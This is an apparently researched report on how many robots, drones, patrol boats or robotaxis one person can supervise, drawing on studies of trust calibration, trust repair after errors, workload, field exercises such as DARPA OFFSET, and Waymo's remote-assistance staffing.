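Hartzler and colleagues combined ratings, behaviour and results in one experiment. Their 28 participants, 11 of whom had served in the armed forces, looked for 20 survivors of a simulated tornado in Houston and sent them supplies. Each person flew four missions of 12 minutes, two with four drones and two with eight over an area about twice as large. Software suggested flight paths. The participants were not told that it switched every three minutes between good suggestions and poor ones, which could lead a drone into smoke or out of the search area.

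Participants rated their trust in the suggestions from 1 to 5 by pressing a key. They could do this at any time, and a prompt flashed 30 seconds after each rating.

Participants checked 81% of the sets of suggestions before deciding. Of the sets they didn't read, they rejected 96 and accepted 23. They accepted unread suggestions more often when they had just reported high trust, so their ratings agreed moderately with their behaviour. When they checked, they accepted good suggestions nearly three times as often as poor ones, which is evidence of calibration that the ratings alone could not have provided.

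In missions that opened with poor suggestions, participants rejected more of the good ones that came later. Some of those rejections may have been sensible, because each suggested path started from where the drone had been when the software made the suggestion. If a participant accepted late, the drone first had to go back to that point.

Participants found 91% of the survivors with four drones and 83% with eight. The eight-drone missions spread the same number of survivors over a larger area, so the drop does not prove that eight drones were too many to supervise. Trust was about the same with four drones as with eight, and it did not correlate meaningfully with performance. Hartzler and colleagues suspect that the workload was too low to force hard choices. Operators who have time to check four out of five suggestions seldom have to rely on trust, but misplaced trust would do much more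 harm if they could check only one in five.

The rating method would also need improvement before a crew could use it, because participants ignored the prompts so often that researchers had to remind them aloud.

### How far trust recovers after an error

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) asked 30 people to rate their trust in a robot from 0 to 100 at each stage of two construction tasks. Average trust was 65.3 when participants had only read about the robot, and rose to 76.5 when it delivered materials successfully and displayed a happy face. Trust fell to 57.0 after the robot failed. The robot then apologized with a sad face, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the 19.5 points lost. In the second task, the apology recovered 38% of the loss.

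The first apology raised trust back to about its level before people saw the robot work, but it did not restore the trust the robot had earned by succeeding. The failure had lowered trust by 1.7 times as many points as the success had raised it, close to the ratio of 1.5 that Kalluri assumed in his simulation.

It is less clear how much of the recovery the apology caused. All 30 people received it, so there is no comparison with people who only had time to calm down. The sad face and the spoken apology also came together, so their effects can't be separated.

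Researchers have compared apologies with other ways of repairing trust, but no method has proved clearly best. A 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert, as summarised by Webb and Hunt, found that apologies work better soon after the error and that explanations work less well when the error is severe. Promises have had inconsistent effects, which are hard to isolate because researchers often study promises together with apologies or explanations. In Kox's experiment with the dried-up river, an explanation given before the failure did not reduce the loss of trust afterwards.

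The methods also differ in what the operator can learn from them. Suppose boat four loses track of a contact because spray has covered its camera. If the boat only apologizes, the officer learns nothing about how it will perform next time. If it explains that spray was the cause, she learns when to expect the problem again and that the other boats may have it too. If it promises to slow down in heavy spray, she can check whether it does.

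Repeated good performance is the most direct evidence that a robot is reliable, but it takes time to gather. Webb and Hunt cite a 2021 study by Guo and Yang in which trust rose as people watched a robot complete tasks. Suppose a fault has cut a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 70%, and engineers say they have fixed it. The chance that its next ten answers are all right is 35% if they have and 3% if they haven't, so ten correct answers in a row are good evidence of a repair. Three in a row are weak evidence, because the faulty classifier would get three right about a third of the time. An officer who checks only a few contacts per boat may need several watches to check ten.

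When one robot in a group is faulty, the operator may not know it at first. In *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020), operators correctly judged whether a faulty robot was affecting the swarm 55% of the time in the first scenario, and 96% and 89% of the time in the next two. The paper reports that people regained trust in the swarm even when the repair consisted of removing the faulty robot. Removing the robot changes the swarm as well as the operator's opinion of it, so the regained trust is more likely to be justified.

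### The pull-down effect

After boat four fails, the officer may judge each boat by its own record and keep her opinion of the other five, which is called component-specific trust. Or she may judge the fleet as a whole and trust all six boats less, which is called system-wide trust. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) describes the same distinction for drivers. A driver whose adaptive cruise control fails may stop trusting only that function, or the car's other automated functions too.

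Early experiments found system-wide trust, meaning that problems with one device lowered people's trust in others. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, one less reliable than the other. The less reliable aid lowered people's trust in the more reliable one. In *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, when an aircraft's oxygen masks failed, airline passengers' trust in its other automated devices usually dropped nearly as much as their trust in the masks.

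Shaw (2022) reports a test closer to fleet supervision in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, written for the U.S. Air Force. 161 students supervised four simulated drones that identified vehicles in photographs as friendly or enemy. Students could accept an identification without checking it or look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. All four drones were always right for some students, while for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. Some students also learned each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every answer.

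Students who had a faulty drone but no accuracy figures or feedback trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. They therefore spent time on three perfect drones when they could have been checking the faulty one. Students who received both the figures and the feedback rated the faulty drone lower than the others, as they should have, but identified targets only slightly more accurately. Shaw concludes that even perfect knowledge of the drones' performance may not be enough to remove the effect. Because the students got the figures and feedback together, the experiment can't show which one made their trust more accurate.

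System-wide trust is sometimes justified. If boat four's error came from a defect in software that all six boats run, the officer should doubt all of them. She has little reason to doubt boats with clean lenses if the cause was salt on boat four's lens. The experimenters made the good drones perfect regardless of what happened to the bad one, so doubting the good drones was always wrong. Shaw suggests that judging machines separately may be more accurate only when their functions really differ.

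### Fighter pilots and drone groups

In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, Joseph Lyons and his colleagues tested the effect on people with relevant experience. The participants were 13 active and retired fighter pilots, according to Dolan (2024) in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Each flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator, accompanied by four drones. One drone made an error in four of the scenarios, and all the drones worked properly in the other two.

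Mator and Piper describe the error in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides made when the team was still collecting data and planned to recruit 16 pilots. The faulty drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, pilots each chose one drone to attack an important ground target and rated their trust in the drones. Some scenarios used one type of drone and others used two, because the researchers thought that visible differences might help pilots judge each drone separately.

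The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three. Pilots found the faulty drone more mentally demanding, and they reported less workload with drones they trusted more. Mixing the types made no significant difference. Lyons told Dolan that this surprised him and that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the types.

Dolan's article attributes the result to the pilots' expertise. This is plausible because fighter pilots routinely keep track of several aircraft, but other differences from Shaw's experiment could also explain it. The pilots either noticed the error themselves or heard about it from the controller, so they resembled Shaw's informed students more than his uninformed ones. Their faulty drone made one brief error that it corrected, while Shaw's misidentified three targets in ten. No students flew the pilots' scenarios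 for comparison. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest pull-down effect. Lyons called the sample "pretty small" and said other researchers need to repeat the work with other people and in other settings.

The question matters more as each person has more machines. In an invented example, an officer spends two minutes an hour on each boat she trusts and four on each boat she distrusts. Each boat has a 5% chance of making a visible error during a watch.

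| Boats | Chance that at least one makes a visible error | Minutes per hour if she trusts all | If she distrusts only the boat that failed | If she distrusts all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26% | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| 12 | 46% | 24 | 26 | 48 |
| 20 | 64% | 40 | 42 | 80 |

An officer who doubts all her boats after an error has time to check them if she supervises six. With 20 boats, those checks would take 80 minutes of work an hour, and an error that could cause this reaction occurs in almost two out of three watches. She would have to skip some of the checks she now considers necessary or call for help. A navy that bases its staffing on the 40-minute figure is assuming that its officers will judge each boat separately.

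### Training people for failures

Crews can also prepare for errors. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of doing this in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*. Thirty teams of three photographed ground targets with a simulated drone. In each team, two participants served as navigator and photographer. The pilot was a person in another room who followed a script and posed as an autonomous agent.

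Ten teams received coordination training. During a 40-minute practice mission, their pilot sent or requested essential information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60, to get the others used to sharing information early. Another ten received trust-calibration training. They learned that the agent was still in development, made mistakes and would require persistence. During practice, the agent was slow to answer, and a researcher told them to send the message again. The remaining ten teams received control training.

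Every team then flew five 40-minute missions, with two failures in each of the last four. Some were equipment failures, such as the photographer's display losing its flight data. In others, the pilot misunderstood messages or, in a simulated cyberattack, flew towards an enemy position while claiming to be on course.

Coordination training helped teams handle failures of the pilot, and those teams also photographed targets more efficiently than the control teams. Johnson and colleagues had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with failures of the pilot, but they found neither effect. The coordination-trained teams' habit of sending information promptly may have helped them work through the pilot's misunderstandings. Equipment failures required them to find new routes for information, such as passing messages through another teammate,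 which the training had not covered.

Calibration training affected trust but did not significantly improve performance. After the last mission, teams given this training agreed more strongly than the others with the statement "I trusted the pilot", and their answers had hardly changed since the first mission. This evidence is not very firm, because the difference from the coordination teams only just reached statistical significance, and the groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, goodwill and integrity.

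The study also leaves uncertain whether the training calibrated trust or only protected it. If the warning had just taught people early what the others learned from experience, all the teams should have ended with similar trust, but the teams without the warning ended with less. Either they trusted the pilot too little by then or the warned teams trusted it too much, and the study has no benchmark for deciding which.

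Trust had little chance to affect results in this experiment because only the pilot could fly the drone. Participants who distrusted it could only keep trying to communicate or give up. The officer on the night watch can also take over the steering or assign another boat, so calibrated trust could matter more to her. But Johnson's teams had two people for one drone, so their success does not show that the same training would work for one person with six.

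### Repairing trust or seeking enough of it

Webb and Hunt argue that researchers have focused too much on repairing trust after an error. They want teams to "satisfice" trust, meaning to keep it good enough for the task. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, which presented an earlier version of the idea in 2023, divides trust into estimates of a teammate's capability, predictability and integrity. The necessary combination of these estimates must reach a threshold before the mission can proceed effectively. The paper's working hypothesis is that the least trusted member limits trust in the whole team, but a task that involves only some members needs enough trust only among them.

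The level of trust a robot needs to work alone depends on the situation. A slow robot that maps an empty building needs little, while a drone flying near civilians needs much more. When trust is too low, the team can try to raise it, or give a person more control so that less trust is required. When trust is too high for what the robot can do, a warning about the robot's limits can reduce it.

There is still a good case for repairing trust. If engineers have fixed a boat and the officer refuses to believe it, she keeps making unnecessary checks. Apologies, explanations and promises take little time or effort, and researchers have tested all three in experiments. But an apology can raise trust in a boat that is no better than before, so aiming only to restore the old trust score could turn a justified loss of trust into overtrust.

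Aiming for sufficient trust avoids treating a higher trust score as a goal in itself. It also suits crews that must work with unfamiliar robots, for instance when they take over another ship's boats and have no time to build trust through experience. But an officer can trust a boat enough to send it out and still be wrong about what it can do, so somebody has to set the threshold for sufficient trust using evidence about the boat.

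Webb and Hunt's framework would estimate trust continuously during a mission and adjust the robots' behaviour or autonomy when trust was insufficient. They present it as an outline, and researchers have so far tested only parts of it. In one experiment they describe, 22 people each searched a room of about 200 square metres with two robots. The researchers deliberately interrupted communications during the search. One participant said of the silence, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Changes in trust afterwards correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they had used more.

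The correlation suggests that a nearby robot might detect falling trust without survey prompts, which Webb and Hunt consider unwelcome in real missions. This would be of little use with an officer who supervises boats from shore and never moves alongside them. The system would have to rely on signals such as how often she checks or overrides a boat, but these also change when she is busy.

The proposal's main fallback is also a problem for small crews. If the officer's trust in boat four falls below the threshold, she can take over its steering, but that leaves her little attention for the other five. If the pull-down effect lowers her trust in all six, she cannot steer them all. She would have to stop some boats, call in more operators, or let boats continue even though she trusts them less than the mission requires.

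## Simulator studies and field exercises on the number of robots per person

Estimates of how many robots one person can supervise vary widely. At NASA, operators expected problems in going from four aircraft to ten. In a November 2021 exercise at a U.S. Army training site, part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one commander sent out more than 100 drones and ground robots in a single shift, though some were simulated. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the supervisors had very different work to do for each machine.

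### The supposed limit of four

The NASA result comes from a conference paper by researchers at Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology, which Aerospace America described and quoted. The researchers flew five drones at once at a test site, with each supervisor monitoring only one. They then simulated the supervision of several aircraft at a time and asked operators what the display should look like. Operators shown static mock-ups with ten vehicles feared that following them all would leave much less attention for the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new display. This conclusion is based on expert opinion about static images, not on evidence that people tried to supervise ten moving aircraft and failed.

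The firm limit of four comes from Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who heard the presentation. She told the magazine that the authors had firmly indicated that more than four aircraft would be problematic, and she welcomed this as the first practical figure for the ratio. The passages the magazine quotes from the paper are more cautious. They compare four vehicles with ten on one kind of display, so they don't show how people would manage six, or ten on a display designed for ten. Michael Politowicz, one of the authors, said the number depends on what the operator has to do and the results may not apply to every kind of drone operation.

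Another finding, which may matter more for staffing, is that operators consistently said they could not monitor several vehicles at once. They could focus on only one issue at a time, and they wanted automation to handle the routine work so that they could deal with emergencies. A supervisor who works this way can oversee many aircraft as long as no two need her at the same time. If each aircraft is in trouble 1% of the time, independently of the others, a fleet of four will have two or more in trouble at once for about 36 minutes in every 1,000 hours. With ten aircraft, the figure is more than four hours, about seven times as long for a fleet two and a half times as large.

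### Earlier estimates and the 70% rule

Earlier experiments had produced a wide range of numbers. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, list results of two, four, five and eight aircraft per operator, and one of 12 missiles. A missile does not have to land or return, so its operator has fewer decisions to make. They conclude that the number of vehicles a person can handle depends mainly on how much of the work the vehicles do themselves. Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-UAS HITL*, came to a similar view at NASA. They also pointed out that NASA's first displays for avoiding other aircraft were designed for one vehicle per pilot, so designers could not simply add more vehicles to them.

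Chancey and Politowicz also cite a 2007 study by Cummings and Guerlain, in which operators' performance dropped significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Planners can use this threshold to correct the fan-out formula, which gave a limit of 11 robots for the operator in the earlier example. If she must stay below 70%, she can supervise only seven, because seven keep her busy 64% of the time and an eighth would raise that to 73%.

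### Approving each action or vetoing some of them

The number of robots per person also depends on what the robots may do without permission. The operator is "in the loop" if the robots need approval to act, and "on the loop" if they can act unless the operator vetoes it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 boats each propose an action every ten minutes and an operator needs 15 seconds to review each proposal. The boats would make 600 proposals an hour, which would take 150 minutes to review. Approval-based control would need at least three operators, each busy for 50 minutes of every hour. Under veto-based control, a single operator could review one proposal in ten, which would take 15 minutes an hour, but the other 540 actions would go ahead unreviewed.

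She could also approve actions for whole groups. If each group of ten boats makes one proposal, she reviews 60 proposals an hour, which again takes 15 minutes. She now approves every action, but she no longer examines what each boat will do, and she can miss one bad instruction among nine good ones. A rule requiring human approval therefore does not determine how closely anyone checks a particular boat.

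When the operator is busy, boats that need approval stop and wait, while boats under veto-based control carry on. Waiting is safer for a boat about to approach an unfamiliar vessel but more dangerous for one that needs to turn away from a ferry. A navy could require approval for approaching unfamiliar vessels and let boats turn away from ferries unless an officer vetoes it. The number of boats per officer would then depend on how often the boats meet unfamiliar vessels.

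### What drone experts would hand over

Operators who can choose what to automate may base the choice more on trust than on workload. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, from three universities and NASA Langley, tested this in *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*. Their ten participants had a drone licence or at least ten hours of flying experience. They watched videos of 6 or 12 simulated drones delivering packages in a suburb of Waco, Texas. For each of five stages of the delivery, they rated who should do the work on a scale from 0 (manual only) to 100 (automation only).

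Participants leaned towards automation with both fleets, averaging 72 for six drones and 77 for 12. Neither this difference nor the difference in reported workload was statistically significant. Participants who trusted the automation more were more willing to let it handle the flight out, the delivery and the return. Trust made no significant difference for the two planning stages before take-off, perhaps because people can correct a mistake while the drones are still on the ground.

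Twelve drones may still be harder to supervise than six. The workload difference came close to significance, and ten participants are too few to rule out a real effect. Participants only watched, so they never felt the pressure of having to act. Six drones may also have been too many. One expert said that six was "already a lot" and put the cutoff at four, and another described having to divide their attention between batteries and cameras with more than four. These remarks are consistent with Stouffer's figure, but they come from people looking at a display that gave every drone its own camera view and battery level.

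The link between trust and automation is also less certain than the results suggest, because the analysis treats each person's answers about six and 12 drones as if they came from two different people. The experiment measured what people would prefer, not what they would do when drones were carrying real packages. If the preference holds in real operations, however, two officers with identical boats could want to supervise very different numbers of them.

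### From 25 delivery drones to 100

The strongest claim that the number of drones per pilot hardly matters comes from a study of working pilots at Wing, a drone delivery company. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had the pilots supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth on a version of their usual displays. The researchers aimed to keep 25 to 30 drones in flight in one 60-minute trial and 80 to 100 in the other. During each trial, a crewed aircraft came near the drones, then two more did, and finally the weather turned bad enough that the pilot should pause operations.

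Workload, estimated from body sensors and an eye tracker, generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the trials. The pilots also answered questions about the situation well. The researchers conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse. *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025) questions the same theory for highly autonomous drones.

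"Debunk" is too strong a word for what this study shows. Only six pilots apparently supervised the large fleet, and a study of that size can easily miss a moderate increase in workload. All of them supervised the small fleet first, so practice may have made the large one easier. The study was a collaboration with Wing, which has a commercial interest in high ratios of aircraft to pilots. The researchers chose conditions that they expected to have little effect and planned to test harder ones in a second phase.

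The result is still plausible, because the pilots had almost nothing to do for any particular drone. The drones flew their routes and responded to most events without help. The pilots mostly watched the display of crewed air traffic, and they could pause the whole operation with one command. The questions that tested their awareness were also about the airspace. One asked which aircraft in the outer part of the traffic display was the most erratic, and another asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes. A pilot could answer both without knowing what any one drone was doing.

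An invented calculation shows why this matters. Suppose weather and air traffic take ten minutes of a pilot's time per hour, however many drones are flying. If each drone also needs one minute of help for every 50 hours it flies, going from 25 drones to 100 raises the pilot's work from 10.5 minutes an hour to 12, an increase she would hardly notice. But if each drone needs one minute of help every hour, her work rises from 35 minutes an hour to 110, which is more than one person can do.

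The trials included only events that affect many drones at once. They did not include a failing motor or a lost radio link on a single drone, which would have required the pilot to find one drone among a hundred and diagnose the fault. The study therefore supports high ratios for a delivery service on a normal day, but it provides little evidence about days when individual drones malfunction.

### Changes in fleet size and interruptions

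Most experiments keep the number of vehicles constant, but real fleets change size, for example when a boat breaks down or an officer takes over three boats from a colleague. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied such changes with 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips in which a flock of coloured drones crossed the screen and one vanished. After each clip, they named the missing drone's colour and rated the workload from 1 to 7.

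In the first study, with 16 people, the flock had between four and 20 drones and changed by at most two from one clip to the next. After a small reduction, people tended to rate their workload as high as or higher than when the flock had been that size all along. After a small increase, they tended to rate it the same or lower. The second study, with 18 people, found the same pattern for changes of four drones but not for changes of eight or more. Small changes had little effect on accuracy. Larger increases made people less accurate, and larger reductions made them more accurate.

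Hunt and colleagues think that effort lingers after a small reduction, while a large change shocks the operator into a mental reset. But they had predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, and rated workload instead stayed closer to that level after them. They still count this as support for their hypothesis. The paper reports averages and standard errors but no significance tests.

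A simpler explanation than lingering strain is that people based each rating partly on the one before. Someone who has just rated 12 drones as a 5 may not notice the difference when shown 10, and may give another 5. A drop from 20 drones to 8 is obvious, so they rate the new clip afresh.

Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots gradually and, where possible, removing them in larger steps. Adding them gradually is sensible, because accuracy fell when many drones appeared at once. An officer who takes over six boats from a damaged ship would face a similar sudden increase. But watching dots for seven seconds resembles only a small part of her job. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could report a missing drone automatically, and that operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and solving new problems.

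Real work also involves interruptions that a quiet experiment leaves out. Chancey and Politowicz designed a study in which people with drone or pilot experience watch ten-minute recordings of two or four air taxis. At intervals, the participant turns away to do a memory task, which stands in for radio calls or a problem with one vehicle. The recording then stops and the participant answers questions about where the aircraft are and what they are doing. The researchers vary the length and frequency of the interruptions so that they can distinguish between a supervisor forgetting what she knew and missing what changed while she was away. Only eight of a planned 30 people had taken part by October 2024, when they presented the design.

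### One commander and a hundred robots in a mock town

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme ran six field exercises in mock towns that the Army uses for training. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's two commanders during the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The robots were small drones and wheeled vehicles that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. They searched the town for printed markers that stood for hostile fighters, explosives and an important target. The commander worked in a room with no view of the robots and saw a three-dimensional model of the town through a virtual reality headset.

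Most of the commander's orders applied to groups of robots. The team prepared a mission plan in advance, and one signal from the commander could start a phase in which many robots inspected buildings in one part of the town. The robots planned their own routes and tried to get past obstacles by themselves. The commander could also write new orders during the mission and pick the robots individually or let the software choose suitable ones nearby.

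The headline figure of 100 is a total that includes simulated robots. On 16 November the team had 91 real robots ready and sent out 74 of them during the first 35 minutes, while official visitors watched. It then added 30 simulated ones, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. They were not all working at the same time, because drones came back for new batteries and the simulated enemy put many robots out of action early on.

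#### How 3% overload fits with frequent overload

Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with overload starting at 60. Adams and colleagues stress that only about 3% of the estimates reached that level. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work and operations, describes workload in the same exercise as repeatedly crossing the overload threshold. Both descriptions are accurate, since 377 of the 12,181 estimates were in the overload range, or about 31 minutes in 17 hours, but these were spread over eight of the 12 shifts.

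The estimates that showed overload also came in clusters. During the visitors' 35 minutes on 16 November, about one estimate in six showed overload. The commander would normally have waited for blocked robots to free themselves, but with visitors watching, started sending new orders sooner. An average over 17 hours doesn't show such periods. An officer who is overloaded for 3% of a four-hour watch is overloaded for only about seven minutes, but several boats may need her during that time.

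The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November, when the commander had only 30 simulated robots. The radio network had been failing for most of an hour, the team was restarting the system, and the commander was trying to give orders that did not go through. About half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated robots at work, and the workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range. Managing 30 robots on the faulty system therefore took more effort than managing over 100 once it was working, although simulated robots never got blocked and so were easier to manage than real ones.

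The workload estimates are rough. The software based them on heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker. For visual workload, Adams and colleagues instead used an average value from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. This value didn't change with how much the commander had to look at, although one of the two commanders considered visual work the largest part of the load. The noise meter failed during every shift, and speech data were missing for several. While these problems could have made the estimates too low, stress probably made them too high, because it raises the heart rate and can make a person who is standing still appear to be working hard physically.

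Both commanders had also helped to develop the system and had been on the team since 2017. They could repair a display fault during a mission, which an ordinary watch officer could not. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions, but cover workload in much more detail than mission results. The exercise shows that two experts could command a swarm of this size, but not how many robots a newly trained sailor could command, or how well.

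#### The people around the commander

The commander was the only person giving orders to the robots, but many others kept them working:

- A team member in another area ran the dispatcher, the software that turned the commander's orders into instructions for individual robots.
- Another told the commander which plans and orders to issue.
- Safety spotters stood in the field and watched for danger.
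- A ground crew set out the robots, restarted them after network failures and changed their batteries.
- Someone walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive drones that the simulated enemy had disabled.
- The researcher who studied the commanders also relayed radio messages to and from them.

The off-duty commander often helped to prepare the robots as well. So although the exercise had about one operator per 100 vehicles, its total staff was much larger. The drones could fly for ten to 20 minutes. Keeping 80 of them in the air continuously with batteries that last 15 minutes would require 320 battery changes an hour. If each change took one minute, this task alone would occupy more than five people full time.

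Both commanders also said that talking to colleagues added to their workload, and one found it especially hard when a colleague switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new orders. In the last shift, the two commanders divided the town between them. One reported less work, being able to trust the other with half the town. The other reported more, because of the extra talk and having to work out which of them had caused what near the boundary. A second officer on watch might therefore not halve the load.

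#### When the commander could not trust the software

One commander reported feeling "red lined" when having to pick robots by hand. The software that chose robots for a task did not distinguish between simulated drones and real ones. In some tests, the commander had to launch only simulated drones, because a real one taking off unexpectedly could have injured the safety spotters. The commander therefore had to search the launch area for the right drones instead of leaving the choice to the software.

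The commander's distrust was well calibrated, since the software could make this mistake. The distrust still reduced the number of robots the commander could handle, just as undertrust did in the fan-out examples. Calibrated trust therefore does not always allow a larger fleet. When the software is unreliable, a well-informed operator will check it more and supervise fewer robots, and a navy can restore the larger number only by fixing the software.

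The prepared plans, by contrast, needed little work from the commander. Approving actions in large groups saved time, but it made each approval more important. One commander described great anxiety at the start of a mission because a single wrong signal could have serious consequences. The only real way to change a plan when new information arrived was to give separate orders.

### Why four and a hundred can both be right

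The supervisors in the NASA studies had to know the position, condition and flight path of each aircraft. The OFFSET commander mostly had to know what each group was doing, and the Wing pilots what was happening in the airspace around their drones. People managed large numbers of vehicles when each needed little attention, but struggled when they had to deal with them one by one. Picking individual robots by hand overloaded even the OFFSET commander, who could direct a hundred of them in groups.

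The consequences of a mistake also differed. The OFFSET team could accept losing cheap drones, and some of its older ones fell out of the sky on 17 November, a windy day. An air taxi supervisor cannot accept the loss of even one aircraft. The same person therefore has a lower fan-out when the vehicles carry passengers.

| Study | Vehicles per person | What the person did | Trouble and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
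| NASA Langley mock-ups | 10 | Commented on the display | None; static pictures |
| Videos for drone experts | 6 or 12 | Watched and chose what to automate | Normal deliveries |
| Hunt's online studies | 4 to 24 | Spotted a missing drone | One drone vanished; 7 seconds |
| Wing simulator | About 25 to 100 | Watched the airspace and could pause flights | Nearby aircraft and bad weather; 60 minutes |
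| OFFSET | About 100, some simulated | Directed groups and sometimes single robots | Lost links, crashes and blocked robots; up to 3.5 hours |

The officer with the patrol boats falls between these cases. Her boats steer themselves, as Wing's drones do, but she must examine each unclassified contact herself. If each boat reports one every 20 minutes and she needs two minutes to study the images, six boats keep her busy 60% of the time and seven bring her to the 70% limit, however well they steer. Software that halved the number of reports would let her supervise up to 14 boats, provided it did not do so by missing contacts it should report.

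OFFSET avoided most of this work by using printed markers that the robots' cameras could easily recognise. Adams and colleagues expect that a system that has to identify real people and objects would make more errors, and that showing its confidence might add to the commander's workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises, but outdoors the pictures were too poor and the links too unreliable for it to be very useful. A naval officer who needs a clear picture to check a boat's classification could have the same problem.

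Only OFFSET combined real failures with long shifts and lost links. Robots lost contact when they entered buildings or moved out of sight of the base station. At one point the team kept giving orders although the position data on the display were at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," one commander said afterwards. In another DARPA programme, Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or GPS, according to *GURU*. But while the link is down, such a trial tests only whether the aircraft can continue alone.

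Even OFFSET's longest shifts kept people busy giving orders and rescuing robots. A patrol officer is more likely to spend hours with nothing to do before one boat makes a mistake that it does not report. None of these studies measured how soon a person in charge of many vehicles notices such a mistake during a long, quiet night.

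## Staffing records from fleets already in service

Robotaxi companies run driverless cars day and night, so their staff work the long, ordinary shifts that experiments leave out. The companies also leave a fuller public record than any navy. Their cars use public streets, where passers-by notice when one stalls, and the companies need permits from state agencies that can demand figures. In February 2026, U.S. Senator Edward Markey also sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff. The published replies include *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the driverless truck company Aurora, and a ten-page letter from Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator.

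Remote robotaxi support is easier than military supervision in several ways. A robotaxi keeps to an approved area, can usually pull over if it cannot interpret a situation, and carries passengers who can report trouble. A tow truck can collect it, and no enemy is trying to jam its radio. The staff also have a narrower job. The officer on the night watch sets her boats' tasks and has to notice when one goes wrong, whereas Waymo's remote staff do not watch the cars and only answer queries that the cars send.

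### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published on 17 February, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. The fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 cars by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, the ratio would be one agent for about 57 cars.

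Dividing the whole fleet by the number of agents overstates each agent's load, because cars that are charging, parked or being cleaned rarely need advice. Waymo's cars drove just over four million miles a week in February. Assuming they averaged 15 miles an hour including stops, about 1,600 were on the road at any given time on average, or 23 per agent. That ratio would be higher on a Saturday evening and lower before dawn.

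The ratio also understates how many people the fleet needs. Filling 70 seats around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, which is nearly 300 people at 40 hours each, or about 350 with leave and training. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) says that Waymo "employs" 70 remote operators, but 70 is the number on duty at any one time. According to Waymo's letter, the agents are also a relatively small portion of the staff behind the fleet, who include mechanics, electricians and depot workers. Most of the people who support older military drones also work away from a console.

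### How a robotaxi gets help

Waymo's driving software initiates a request to a pool of agents when it finds a situation ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed alone. The system assigns the request to a free agent certified for that type of request. Requests range from simple questions, such as whether the car is clean, to finding a path around an obstacle.

The agent then looks at the scene. techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, a web copy of a press article, reports that Waymo's agents get live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect. The reply to Markey from Zoox, a robotaxi company, describes a tool that gives agents what the car's sensors pick up, including sound, and the car's planned actions. Motional's cars send a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. Motional's agents can see only outside the car, so they can't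 check on a passenger.

The car's software stays in control while it waits for an agent's answer, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. The software can also reject advice or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. After advising a car, the agent returns to the pool, and the next request may come from any other car.

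The median time for a signal to travel one way between a car and a centre is about 150 milliseconds for American centres and about 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. The whole exchange, including the time the agent needs to look and respond, takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

A separate Event Response Team of senior agents, all based in the United States, handles crashes. They deal with police and passengers, collect data and arrange towing. The car is designed to pull over after a collision whether or not an agent confirms it, but may still need help. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, and stopped in its lane, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. The student reported minor injuries.

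#### Advice the car could not check

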